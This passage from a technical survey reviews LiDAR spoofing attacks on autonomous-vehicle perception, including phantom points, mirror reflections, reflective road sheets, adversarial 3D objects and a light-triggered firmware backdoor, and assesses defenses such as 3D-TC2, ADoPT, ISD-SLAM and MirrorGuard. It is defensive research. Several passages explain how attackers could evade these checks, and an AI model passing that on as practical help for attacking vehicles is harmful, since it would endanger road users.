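A motion check is therefore most likely to catch a phantom when it first appears. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes one called 3D-TC2. While an object detector draws boxes around the objects in the current frame, a second neural network, MotionNet, predicts the same scene from the previous 20 frames. Its prediction is an overhead map with each cell labelled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background.

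The software lays the detector's boxes over this map and counts the labels inside each one. If the detector reports a car but most of the cells in its box are not labelled as vehicle, the software flags the car as a possible phantom. A newly injected object does not appear in earlier frames, so MotionNet should have predicted background there.

You et al. tested this check on ten scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They inserted one phantom of at most 200 points about 8 m ahead in each of 362 frames and left the preceding frames clean. The check caught over 98% of the phantom cars that had fooled the object detector. With PointPillars as the detector, it caught 95% of phantom cyclists and 57% of phantom pedestrians; with SECOND, it caught only 46% and 47%.

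You et al. attribute the weak results to MotionNet, which correctly classifies about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists. That explanation is incomplete, because a network that misses real cyclists should cause false alarms rather than missed phantoms. The detector's bounding boxes probably contribute too, since both tests used the same MotionNet and the result for cyclists still halved.

The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because even on clean frames MotionNet labelled only about 1% of the cells inside nearby cyclist boxes as bicycle. Under the majority rule, the check would therefore flag most real cyclists too. You et al. report no false-positive rate that could settle this. They describe their "recall", 97% for cyclists and 92% for cars, as a measure of how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects, so it does not show how many genuine objects the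 check flags.

The check adds only about 5 ms per frame, but the advertised speed of 41 frames per second relies on PointPillars. With SECOND, which takes 50 ms per frame, the whole system would run at about 18 frames per second.

### Looking for points without a history

A detector's bounding boxes often fit badly, particularly around small or distant objects, so *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the points directly. It estimates how each point has moved over the last ten frames, which cover one second. It then uses these estimates to move the old points to their expected current positions and overlays them on the new frame.

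To estimate the movements, the software fits a small neural network to each pair of frames as they arrive. It minimizes

L = α × L_chamfer + β × L_coherence

The first term is small when every moved point lands near a point in the next frame and every point in the next frame has a moved point near it. If this term is used alone, an attack can easily cause errors, because real points drift toward nearby fake ones that seem to match them. The second term counters these errors by penalizing points in the same cluster for moving in different directions, since the parts of a real object move together.

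The software then groups neighbouring old and new points and deletes every group that contains an old point, leaving only new points. If enough of them remain, it raises an alarm. The score that Cho and colleagues use for this averaged 4.3 for clean frames and 35.3 for attacked frames, with the alarm threshold set at 15. A standard measure of the distance between point clouds barely distinguished clean frames from attacked ones, at 0.11 and 0.13.

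The table gives Cho and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes. They count a false positive when the software flags a clean frame as attacked. The dense phantoms had up to 200 points. The sparse ones had up to 64 and fooled the object detector less than 21% of the time, even without a defense.

| Share of frames | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames flagged, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
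| Dense cars caught | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Dense cyclists caught | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Dense pedestrians caught | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| Clean frames flagged, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Sparse cars caught | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

ADoPT is clearly better on pedestrians and raises far fewer false alarms, though false alarms in 4.5% of frames would still mean about one every two seconds at 10 frames a second. CARLO does no better than chance here, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it stopped more than 90% of phantoms. Counting by frame explains some of the gap. If a frame contains ten real objects and a method wrongly flags 2% of objects, about 18% of clean frames raise an alarm. The LiDAR also differs, since nuScenes used a 32-laser sensor and KITTI, on which Sun and colleagues tested CARLO, used a 64-laser one.

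The ADoPT figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would work on the road. Cho and colleagues chose different settings for dense and sparse phantoms, each to give the best balance of detections and false alarms, but on the road the type of phantom isn't known in advance. The dense setting ignores any group of fewer than 17 points, so it can miss a phantom that the object detector reports as a car, since PointPillars trained on nuScenes can do so from ten points.

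Processing speed is the more serious obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process each frame on a server with a 2018 graphics card, and a car at 60 km/h covers 35 m in that time. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy, but the car still covers nearly 12 m in that time, compared with a braking distance of about 20 m.

### Parked cars, and cars that come into view

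A parked car poses no special difficulty for either method if the LiDAR has already recorded it. MotionNet can predict vehicle cells that don't move, and ADoPT finds earlier points in the right place after correcting for the victim's own motion. But neither study reports separate results for parked cars.

Objects that emerge from behind others are harder to tell from phantoms, because a car coming out from behind a truck is also missing from recent frames. 3D-TC2 would find background under its box and flag it. ADoPT would find a group of new points with no old ones nearby. Cho and colleagues report that hidden objects often cause false alarms and say that older frames help, since they may still contain points from a car that disappeared briefly. But the results stayed nearly constant when they varied the history from 2 to 15 frames, which suggests that the older frames added little in these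 scenes. You and colleagues did not test emerging objects separately.

Where an object first appears could help distinguish a phantom from a real object. A car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m between frames, so a real one can appear only close to something that hid it or to the edge of the sensor's view. A phantom that appears in the middle of a road the LiDAR measured as clear a tenth of a second earlier is near neither. Neither study describes this test. An attacker could get around it by starting the phantom beside a parked van, but would then need a van to be there.

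### After the first frame, the phantom has a history too

Both studies inject a phantom into one frame and leave the earlier frames clean. On the road, an attacker who succeeds once will probably keep injecting the phantom. In the second frame, the phantom already has old points close by, and ADoPT removes from suspicion any group that contains even one old point. 3D-TC2 takes longer to mislead because MotionNet uses the past 20 frames, but those span only one second in nuScenes. The 3D-TC2 paper leaves attacks over several frames to future work.

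Cho and colleagues suggest removing the phantom's points as soon as the software detects them. This keeps the points out of the history, so the phantom looks new in every frame. It works only if the first detection succeeds. ADoPT missed about 3% of dense phantom cars and 15% of sparse ones, and each of those would enter the history and look legitimate from then on.

The same remedy could also prolong a false alarm. If the software deletes the points of a real car that has just come out from behind a truck, that car never acquires a history either, so the software might keep deleting it frame after frame as the car approaches.

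ADoPT also misses a phantom attached to a real object, because the two form one group. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is true of a phantom on the back of a car in the same lane, but not of one that extends a parked car sideways into an otherwise clear lane.

*ATLAS* distinguishes new phantoms from established ones. It tests detectors that combine several frames at the start of an attack, when their memory contains no fake points, and as fake points accumulate in it. Tests of motion-based checks should make the same distinction.

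### Keeping the laser on a moving car

A phantom can persist from frame to frame only if the attacker keeps hitting the LiDAR with the laser. Early tracking systems did this for targets moving at little more than walking pace. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used a camera to recognize the LiDAR and a motorized mount to turn the laser. They tested the system on a robot vacuum cleaner and on a car driving at about 5 km/h, both starting 5 m away. The attack was designed to hide real objects rather than add false ones, and imprecise aiming left some of the objects' points visible in several frames.

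In their 2025 driving tests, Sato and colleagues found that a visible-light camera recognized the LiDAR every time at 5 m and never at 10 m. In the same indoor test, an infrared camera, which detects the LiDAR's own laser light, succeeded at least 90% of the time at every distance up to 20 m. Aiming accuracy matters most at the system's full range of 110 m, since a one-degree error misses by 1.7 m at 100 m. The system uses two wide beams to tolerate small errors, but it turns only from side to side, so it needs a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height.

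The published results mix attacks that hide objects with attacks that add them, so the table separates the two.

| Study | Target | Speed | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Robot with a VLP-16 | 0.4 km/h | Hid a pedestrian | Removed at least 90% of the points 95.9% of the time |
| Cao and colleagues | Car with a VLP-16 | About 5 km/h | Hid a traffic cone | Removed at least 90% of the points 92.7% of the time |
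| Sato and colleagues | Car with a Livox Horizon | 60 km/h | Hid a pedestrian | Succeeded at least 96% of the time beyond 20 m, 85% closer in |
| Sato and colleagues | Car with a Hesai AT128 | 60 km/h | Hid a pedestrian | Succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 m, 50% at 20 to 30 m |
| Sato and colleagues | Self-driving vehicle with a VLP-32c | 5 km/h | Hid an inflatable car | The vehicle hit it |
| Sato and colleagues | Car with a VLP-32c | 60 km/h | Added a wall | Injected about 250 to 1,000 points on average, depending on distance |
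| Sato and colleagues | Self-driving vehicle with a VLP-32c | Up to 15 km/h | Added a wall | The vehicle stopped |

The success rates at 60 km/h are all for hiding objects. For a phantom wall at that speed, the study includes the number of points and the angle they covered, but not how often an object detector reported the wall. The only test of a vehicle's reaction to a phantom was run at 15 km/h, the fastest the researchers could drive on the test road.

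The 50% for the AT128 also deserves some caution, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 m even without an attack. The attack therefore seems to have achieved almost nothing at that range. Sato and colleagues explain that the LiDAR's pulses are thinly spread at a distance, so their receiver often missed them, and the attack did not start in those frames. Synchronized injection also needs to detect those pulses, so a phantom may flicker for the same reason.

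A phantom that flickers may still endanger the vehicle. An attacker has to hide an object for many frames in a row to cause a collision, but Sato and colleagues point out that a phantom may trigger hard braking after only a few. A check that needs half a second of observations could finish too late, unless the vehicle waits for its result before braking hard.

### A wall that changes width

The injected wall at 60 km/h had a flaw that comparing frames could reveal. It was meant to stand still on the road, and a real wall fills a wider angle as a car approaches. Sato and colleagues report the average angle that their fake points covered at each distance. The last column of the next table converts this angle into a width, using the midpoint of each distance range.

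| Distance to the wall | Average points injected | Average angle | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 3.0 m |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 6.4 m |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 6.2 m |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.6 m |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 1.7 m |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 0.4 m |

Unlike a real wall, the phantom either shrank or flickered as the car drove toward it. Taken literally, the averages show it shrinking from more than 6 m to less than half a metre, but they may include frames in which the attack failed, in which case it flickered instead.

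ADoPT would not catch this, because a shrinking wall's new points are still next to old ones. 3D-TC2 compares labels, not sizes. Checking that a solid object keeps its dimensions would be a simple addition, although real objects also seem to change width when they turn or pass behind something. The attacker could avoid the shrinking by aiming better at short range, where the direction to a roadside spoofer changes fastest, but the infrared tracker was also weakest there. When the researchers pushed a LiDAR toward it on a cart, it located the sensor in nearly every frame beyond 6 m, but in only 55 to 70% of frames between 2 and 6 m.

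### Comparing the LiDAR with the vehicle's own motion sensors

Fake points can also make a vehicle misjudge its own movement. SLAM software estimates this movement by matching each LiDAR frame to earlier ones, so a false wall that slides toward the vehicle can look like the vehicle moving forward. In simulations on recorded drives, the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* succeeded 87% of the time by moving its false walls back and forth, compared with 23% for a wall that kept its distance from the sensor. The attack keeps each step small enough to stay within the software's limit on movement between frames. An attacker who knows the limit in another motion check could presumably stay within it too.

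The defense proposed with it, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR's estimate with dead reckoning, which works out the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors and the turning of its wheels. Laser light has no effect on either. The software combines the disagreement in direction with the disagreement in speed:

D = w_direction × E_direction + w_speed × E_speed

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR's position estimate and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, the vehicle restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

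In simulation, ISD-SLAM reached a precision of 0.96 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of spoofing it caught) on both test sequences, with weights and threshold tuned on a different course. It also kept large position errors from building up. *D-SLAMSpoof* reports physical trials of the attack but not of the defense, and states that the weights are hard to choose for a route nobody has examined in advance.

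ISD-SLAM protects the vehicle's position estimate, not its object detector. The false walls in the main tests covered 80 degrees, whereas a car 5 to 8 m ahead covers about 15 degrees. A phantom car that leaves most of the scene intact may hardly disturb the position estimate, so the vehicle could brake for it without ISD-SLAM raising an alarm.

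## Which phantoms need no timed laser at all?

The checks so far look for signs of an attacker's laser, such as foreign light, a wrong delay, too few points or an unsteady position. Some phantoms need no such laser because their points come from the LiDAR's own light or from software inside the sensor.

| Source of the phantom | What the LiDAR reports | Assumption that fails | Evidence that remains |
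|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror at the roadside | Real echoes in the wrong direction | False points come from foreign or mistimed light, and the laser limits their number | The mirror's outline, dim echoes, a second viewpoint, a thermal camera |
| Reflective sheet on the road | A gap in the road surface | A phantom needs points | Light passing through the supposed car, a camera |
| Specially shaped object | Real echoes in the right place | A phantom consists of false points | The object's true size, a camera |
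| Malicious firmware | Points that software has added | The sensor is honest | Other sensors, verified firmware |

### A mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulse

A pulse that strikes a flat mirror continues in a new direction until it meets an ordinary surface, such as the side of a car. Some of the light then scatters back the same way. The LiDAR times this journey correctly but assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 5 m from the LiDAR and the car is 4 m from the mirror, the LiDAR records

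d = d_mirror + d_object = 5 m + 4 m = 9 m

in the direction of the mirror. The car appears 4 m behind the glass, just where a person looking into the mirror would see it.

A phantom made with a mirror passes every test of the pulse, since the echo comes from the LiDAR's own laser and carries the right fingerprint. When the LiDAR withholds a pulse, the mirror returns nothing. Random firing times scatter the phantom no more than any other real echo. Hu and colleagues proposed comparing the speed given by the Doppler shift with the speed given by the change in measured distance, but this would not detect the phantom either, since both follow from the length of the same path.

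In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on real sensors. Indoors, a mirror produced false points on all four LiDARs they tried, including two with random timing and the Hesai AT128, which uses pulse fingerprinting. Outdoors, they swivelled a mirror by hand beside the route of an electric wheelchair carrying an AT128, and three SLAM programs misjudged the wheelchair's position by 3.5 to 6.0 m. The attack targeted the position estimate, so it doesn't show that an object detector would have reported a car.

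In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested an object detector on a car driving itself with Autoware. They placed mirror tiles at the corner of a turn so that the car's LiDAR picked up a reflection of the car's own body. The detector reported a vehicle with 65% confidence when they used four tiles and 74% when they used six. The car, travelling at 8 km/h, stopped in every successful attack. Depending on the mirror's angle, the phantom appeared well before the turn or only a few metres ahead, where laser spoofers still have difficulty placing one.

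Like a relay, a mirror can only make a phantom appear farther away than itself. On a straight road, a mirror on the verge puts the phantom beyond the verge, out of the car's way. The corner of a turn suits the attacker better because the car's planned path crosses the line behind the mirror. The mirror also has to be near the route. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, the advantage of a carefully chosen position largely disappeared when the mirror was more than 3 m away.

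### How MirrorGuard recognizes a reflection

Density and shadow checks work poorly against mirror phantoms. The mirror hides whatever is behind it, so no background points show through the phantom, and the reflected car hides part of the reflected road, which gives the phantom a realistic shadow. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier defenses on 191 recorded mirror phantoms. CARLO and ADoPT missed all of them, and Shadow-Catcher could not separate them from real vehicles.

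MirrorGuard, published in November 2026, is software that looks for the mirror as well as the phantom. It first searches each frame for flat, upright surfaces that are unusually bright compared with other surfaces at the same distance. It then applies three physical clues to the points beyond such a surface:

- **Outline:** the line from the LiDAR to every phantom point crosses the mirror within its edges.
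- **Opacity:** light cannot pass through the mirror, so a point beyond it in that direction must be a reflection.
- **Dimness:** the mirror absorbs some of the light on the way out and again on the way back.

If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo keeps ρ² of its strength. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light therefore leaves the echo at 64% strength. The recorded phantoms were much darker, at 14 to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings, so the reflected car itself must account for part of the darkness.

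Once the evidence has persisted for about four frames, MirrorGuard deletes the reflected points before they reach the object detector. Deleting them this early matters because a vehicle can stop for points that no detector has recognized as a car. Autoware's detector labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 recorded frames containing one. But with the largest mirror, the phantom formed an obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 frames, which MirrorGuard reduced to one.

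The physical test used nine recordings of the original attack, made with one LiDAR model at one site. MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points, and 98.3% of all the points it removed were reflections. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. When it used the outline alone, only 58% of the points it removed were reflections. Dimness mainly helped find more of the phantom, and without it MirrorGuard removed 89.2% of the phantom's points.

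For the closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions control the car, Bouferroum and colleagues connected Autoware to the driving simulator CARLA.

| Simulated drives | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopped for the phantom | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Following car hit it from behind | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These results are strong for the attack that MirrorGuard was built to stop, but it is less certain how well they carry over to other mirrors and places. Three of MirrorGuard's five authors had also worked on the attack, and one of its secondary alarms uses limits based on that attack's characteristics. This dependence seems modest, because without that alarm and one other, MirrorGuard still removed 94.1% of the phantom's points from the recordings. A neural network called LMNet, trained on the same recordings, removed 98.4%, but only 50% when the mirror's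 angle was outside its training range.

### What an attacker could change

An attacker who knows about the dimness test could choose a brighter object to reflect. Bouferroum and colleagues found this difficult, because a white car in one recording was as dark in the mirror as the others. When they artificially doubled the phantom's brightness, MirrorGuard removed 89% of the phantom's points from the recordings and 82% in simulation, and the simulated car still didn't stop. With the dimness test turned off, MirrorGuard removed 89% from the recordings even when the phantom was 100 times brighter.

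Speed can also cause MirrorGuard to miss phantoms. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one simulated drive in five at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible in only three frames. In both cases, the phantom was also almost too brief for Autoware's tracking software.

MirrorGuard is not designed for moving or curved mirrors, so it offers no tested protection against the swivelling mirror in *MirrorDrift*. It also needs to find the mirror, and a board that returned almost no light of its own would leave no outline to check. However, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the phantom when three-quarters of the board's points were deleted. It still needs dedicated tests in rain and fog, and around glass façades and wet roads.

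MirrorGuard holds back points in suspicious directions while it gathers evidence. In the simulated attacks, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points. A car at 20 km/h travels 4.1 m in 0.73 seconds, so the delay might be a concern for a real pedestrian just beyond the edge of a suspected mirror, though not for one in front of it. When Bouferroum and colleagues put a pedestrian next to a phantom, MirrorGuard deleted at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

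### What other sensors would measure

Yahia and colleagues mounted a thermal camera on their car and pointed it at the phantom. The area was as warm as the ground around it, with no sign of a vehicle. The check works because ordinary glass absorbs most thermal radiation, so the camera measures the mirror's temperature instead of the reflected car's. Hot weather, a dirty lens or a distant mirror makes the difference harder to detect. A real car that has been parked for hours may also be about as warm as the road, so a missing heat source does not prove that an object is a phantom.

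They also suggest comparing the LiDAR data with images from an ordinary camera, which assumes that the phantom exists only in the LiDAR data. That is doubtful, because a household mirror also reflects visible light, and a camera mounted near the LiDAR should record the same reflected car. The camera software would have to recognize the mirror, not just confirm that there is a car.

A second LiDAR could help only if its line of sight to the phantom misses the mirror, so that it detects whatever is really there. If both sensors see the phantom in a flat mirror, they measure it at the same position. In the example with the phantom at 9 m, moving the sensor 1 m to the side shifts the point where its line of sight crosses the mirror's plane by 4/9 of a metre, or 44 cm. That is enough to miss an 80 cm wide mirror if the first LiDAR detects the phantom point through the middle. A wider mirror would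 require sensors farther apart, perhaps on two vehicles.

If the attacker reflects the victim's own car, the phantom's movement is another clue, because the phantom stops at the same instant as the car. The attacker could avoid this by reflecting a parked car instead.

### Objects that a detector misreads

An attacker can also exploit the object detector while leaving the LiDAR data correct. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack by Yang and colleagues that uses a small 3D-printed object at the roadside. Its shape is optimized to raise the detector's confidence that the object is a car and to enlarge the bounding box around it. The phantom is the part of the detected car that does not exist.

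The echoes come from a real object, so they pass every pulse test. A point budget doesn't limit the attack either, because the object returns as many points as any other of its size. The remaining clue is the mismatch between the car-sized detection box and the small object inside it, which a camera could also reveal.

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack digitally on PointRCNN, without printing the object. Average precision for cars was 61.6% under attack and rose to between 70.8 and 72.8% with their local objectness predictor. With CARLO, it stayed almost the same, between 60.2 and 61.7%. Average precision also counts the real cars in each scene, so these figures are only an indirect measure of how many false cars each defense removed. CARLO's poor result is surprising, since most of an enlarged box should be empty, but the comparison may not have reproduced CARLO exactly.

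A flat sheet can produce a phantom with no points at all. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a mirror sheet on the road, which reflected the laser light away and left a gap in the point cloud. Object detectors treated the gap as a car's shadow and reported a car. In physical tests, PointPillars reported the phantom car 100% of the time at 10 m and 98% at 15 m, and a version of SECOND reported it 98% of the time at 10 m.

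The training data is partly the cause. Of 28,242 cars labelled in KITTI, 332 contain no LiDAR points and about 10% contain ten or fewer, probably because the labellers could also look at camera images. A detector trained on these examples learns that a car may be present where there are no points. The results therefore apply to detectors trained on KITTI, and detectors trained on other datasets may be less vulnerable.

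Shadow-Catcher would probably accept this phantom, because the area behind it is as empty as a real shadow. CARLO is more likely to detect it, because a real car blocks beams that travel above the road, while beams passing over a flat sheet continue to the background. Neither prediction has been tested in published work. Kobayashi and colleagues built their own defense, BBValidator, which stopped every attack while keeping detection accuracy high.

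Some attacks work even when the detector makes no mistake. Bouferroum and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary cardboard boxes beside the road caused cautious planning software to stop the vehicle permanently. Testing whether an object is real can't prevent this, because the boxes are real.

### Points added inside the sensor

All these defenses assume that the LiDAR reports what it measured. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (June 2026) breaks that assumption by putting malicious code in the firmware, the software that runs inside the sensor. The code stays inactive through normal use and testing until a brief, modulated light signal activates it. It can then add points to the point cloud or delete them before the data leave the sensor.

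A check at the receiver examines incoming light, but the firmware adds its points later, so they have no pulse, arrival time or optical frequency to test. The activating signal is foreign light, so a silent probe might in principle detect it. But the signal can end before the phantom appears, and the probe's result would have to pass through the same compromised sensor.

The attacker also avoids the difficulty of aiming at a moving target. Activation worked from 300 feet (91 m) away and on a vehicle passing at 35 mph (56 km/h), and reflected light was enough in indoor tests. On a military-style autonomous vehicle, false obstacles forced evasive manoeuvres and ended the mission, and deleting the points of a real obstacle caused a collision. The vehicle's cameras worked normally but did not prevent either outcome, apparently because its software relied mainly on the LiDAR to locate obstacles.

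The researchers developed the code in a closed test environment with technical support from the manufacturer. They showed what such firmware could do once installed, but did not break into a production supply chain. They argue that such a break-in is feasible because many suppliers contribute to a LiDAR and the companies that install it rarely inspect its code.

Firmware signing, which lets a device reject unauthorized software, closes only part of this gap. Some sensors may not check signatures. A malicious supplier can insert code before the manufacturer signs the firmware, and the signature often doesn't cover calibration tables and settings that also affect the measurements. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* recommends runtime attestation, in which the sensor regularly proves to another computer which code it is running. This would expose a change made after the manufacturer approved the firmware.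 Malicious code already in the approved version would pass attestation, so someone also has to inspect the code before approving it.

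## What do false alarms cost, and what should a vehicle do after a detection?

A vehicle meets far more real objects than phantoms, so a check that flags even a small share of real objects as phantoms can raise far more false alarms than true ones (the base-rate problem). This limits how drastically the vehicle can respond to an alarm, because ignoring a real pedestrian is much worse than braking for a phantom.

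### How many false alarms in an hour?

Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of real objects, and the LiDAR records 10 frames a second with 20 objects in each. The number of false alarms per hour is

0.01 × 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 7,200

or two every second. If the vehicle meets one phantom in 10,000 hours of driving (an invented figure), it gets 72 million false alarms for each attack. ADoPT's lower false-alarm rate of 4.5%, which counts whole frames, still gives 1,620 an hour.

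The usual remedy is to wait until the check has flagged the same object in several consecutive frames. The table shows the effect if the check flags a phantom in 95% of frames. One column treats errors as independent, and the next assumes that a wrongly flagged object has an 80% chance of being flagged again in the following frame.

| Frames required | Extra delay | Distance covered at 60 km/h | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, repeating errors | Phantoms caught at the first opportunity |
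|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 7,200 | 7,200 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.7 m | 72 | 5,760 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 3.3 m | 0.7 | 4,600 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 6.7 m | 0.00007 | 2,900 | 77% |

It is more realistic to assume that errors repeat from one frame to the next, because their causes persist. A cyclist half hidden by a parked van is still half hidden a tenth of a second later, and a wet road is still wet. Many of the 2,900 alarms would therefore involve the same objects, but about 590 separate objects an hour would still be flagged in five frames in a row.

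Agreement between different kinds of check should count as stronger evidence of an attack than the same check giving the same result over several frames. A badly fitting bounding box can cause CARLO to raise false alarms for a full second, but it does not affect whether the LiDAR detects light when its own laser has not fired.

### Braking for nothing or hitting something

A vehicle that brakes hard for a phantom may cause a rear-end collision. A vehicle whose software deletes a real object may drive into it without slowing down. If p is the probability that a flagged object is fake, ignoring the object makes sense only if

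(1 − p) × cost of hitting it < p × cost of braking for nothing

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the vehicle should delete a flagged object only when p, the probability that the object is fake, exceeds 99.9%. In the example, requiring three frames with independent errors still leaves about 7,200 false alarms per attack, so p is around 0.01%. For p to exceed 99.9%, false alarms would have to be a thousand times rarer than attacks, or one in ten million hours.

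The cost ratio and the attack rate are guesses, but the gap is so large that better estimates are unlikely to close it. The calculation is more favorable for a vehicle waiting at a traffic light because it can collect evidence for several seconds at little risk.

### Do trackers remember real objects for long enough?

Xiao and colleagues consider it acceptable for a defense to delete real objects occasionally, for two reasons. A distant object matters little at first, and the vehicle can detect it again as it gets closer. Tracking software also adds objects faster than it drops them. In the system they describe, which runs at 30 frames a second, the tracker adds an object after detections in six consecutive frames and drops it after 60 frames without one. A phantom therefore has to be detected for only 0.2 seconds to be added, while a defense would have to delete a real car for two seconds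 before the tracker dropped it. Zhang and colleagues' survey also treats tracking as an advantage for the attacker, because it can turn a flickering phantom into a continuous one.

The driving simulations in which Sato and colleagues hid the car ahead partly support the argument. Sato and colleagues think tracking helped the vehicle with the XT32 avoid every crash, although the attack hid the car from the detector in up to 32% of cases. But tracking did not prevent a crash for the vehicle with the VLP-16 when the attack began 18 m away, even though the tracker had presumably been following the car ahead. At the test speed of 40 km/h, a vehicle covers 18 m in 1.6 seconds, or somewhat longer if it has begun to brake.

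A child who runs out from between parked cars is a harder case, because the tracker has no earlier record to fall back on. The six-frame rule now works against the child. If the defense leaves the child in the data with probability s in each frame, and every deletion restarts the count, the average number of frames before the tracker adds the child is

(1 − s⁶) / ((1 − s) × s⁶)

| Share of frames in which the child remains | Average wait | At 30 frames a second | At 10 frames a second |
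|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 frames | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 90% | 8.8 frames | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 70% | 25 frames | 0.8 s | 2.5 s |

A car at 50 km/h covers 35 m in 2.5 seconds. The formula assumes independent errors, so a defense that keeps making the same mistake would do worse. The argument is therefore reasonable for cars the vehicle has been following, but not for obstacles that appear suddenly at close range. The defense cannot exempt such obstacles, because most phantoms in this research appear the same way.

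### Detectors that miss fewer cars accept more phantoms

Object detectors involve a similar trade-off. Attackers had difficulty hiding cars from the Lyft and nuScenes versions of PointPillars but could easily make them detect phantoms. Sato and colleagues suggest that developers generally tune driving systems to avoid missing real objects, which makes it easier for attackers to add false ones.

*ATLAS* found the same trade-off in nine newer detectors. Those that resisted phantoms better generally resisted hiding attacks worse, and a straight line through their rankings explained 87% of the variation. The table shows four of them. Clean accuracy is their average precision without an attack, phantoms are stationary cars of 500 to 1,000 points, and the hiding attack covers a sector 60 degrees wide.

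| Detector | Frames used | Clean accuracy | Phantoms reported | Real cars hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

All the attacks were simulated. The advantage against hiding attacks disappeared when the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector, and nearly every detector failed to detect the car almost every time.

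Using more frames does not resolve the trade-off. When researchers gave one detector a memory that predicts where objects should be, cars became slightly harder to hide, but phantoms succeeded more often in five of six settings. Existing multi-frame detectors also rely mainly on the newest frame. In one hiding test, a single attacked frame raised the failure rate of a four-frame CenterPoint from zero to about 47%. When the newest frame was clean again, the rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three frames were still corrupted.

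### What rain does to software checks

The studies of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the motion checks did not test these defenses specifically in rain. In *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues argue that rain weakens all of them. A thin film of water makes the road act like a mirror, so laser light bounces away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 m fell by more than 90%.

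CARLO recognizes a phantom by the points behind it, and many of those points come from the road. For phantoms at least 10 m away on a wet road, at most about 10% of the points lay behind the box, and usually none did when the attacker used 20 points or fewer. Real cars can have a far higher share of points behind them, so CARLO accepted the phantoms. Shadow-Catcher accepted them too, because the empty road behind them looked like a shadow. The failure depended on the wet surface, not the rate of rainfall, so it should continue after the rain stops.

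The case against motion checks is weaker. At 13 m, a car returns about 100 points when rain falls at 10 mm an hour and 50 when it falls at 40 mm an hour. Capraru and colleagues note that rainfall can rise from 2 to 12 mm an hour in less than 30 seconds, and they expect such swings to cause false alarms or force defenders to loosen thresholds. But ADoPT and 3D-TC2 use only about one second of past data, and a change spread over 30 seconds is small within that time. Random gaps from one frame to the next seem a more likely problem, and Capraru and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for either check in rain.

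Rain also weakens real echoes more than an attacker's light. In the model that Capraru and colleagues use, the share of an echo that survives rain of R mm an hour from a distance of z metres is

e^(−0.02 × R^0.6 × z)

At 30 mm an hour, about 5% survives from 20 m. Light from a spoofer there makes the trip only once, so about 21% of it should arrive. (The paper's formula for the attacker keeps the round-trip exponent, which understates this advantage.)

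In the simulations, 20 well-chosen points were enough to make PointPillars report a car 10 to 20 m away at every rain level, including dry weather. Rain mainly made real cars look more like phantoms. At 20 to 24 m, a car returned 37 to 46 points to a VLP-16 in dry weather and at most 19 in heavy rain, and the detection rate for real cars fell from 100% to 20%. Each percentage appears to rest on only five distances, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. A defense that required more points in heavy rain would reject real cars.

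### Fog, dust and light from other LiDARs

Capraru and colleagues expect fog, snow and dust to weaken software checks in similar ways, but they did not test this. Nobody appears to have measured how the pulses themselves affect these checks, although the way the checks work gives some indication.

Fog should not set off a silent probe, because droplets can scatter the LiDAR's own light only after it has fired. Pulse fingerprints should also still work in fog, since both pulses in a pair pass through the same droplets. But the weaker pulse may become too faint to detect, and the LiDAR would then reject a real echo. Looking for a second echo behind a suspected phantom is riskier, because fog or dust in front of a real car can also produce two echoes, so this check could flag the car.

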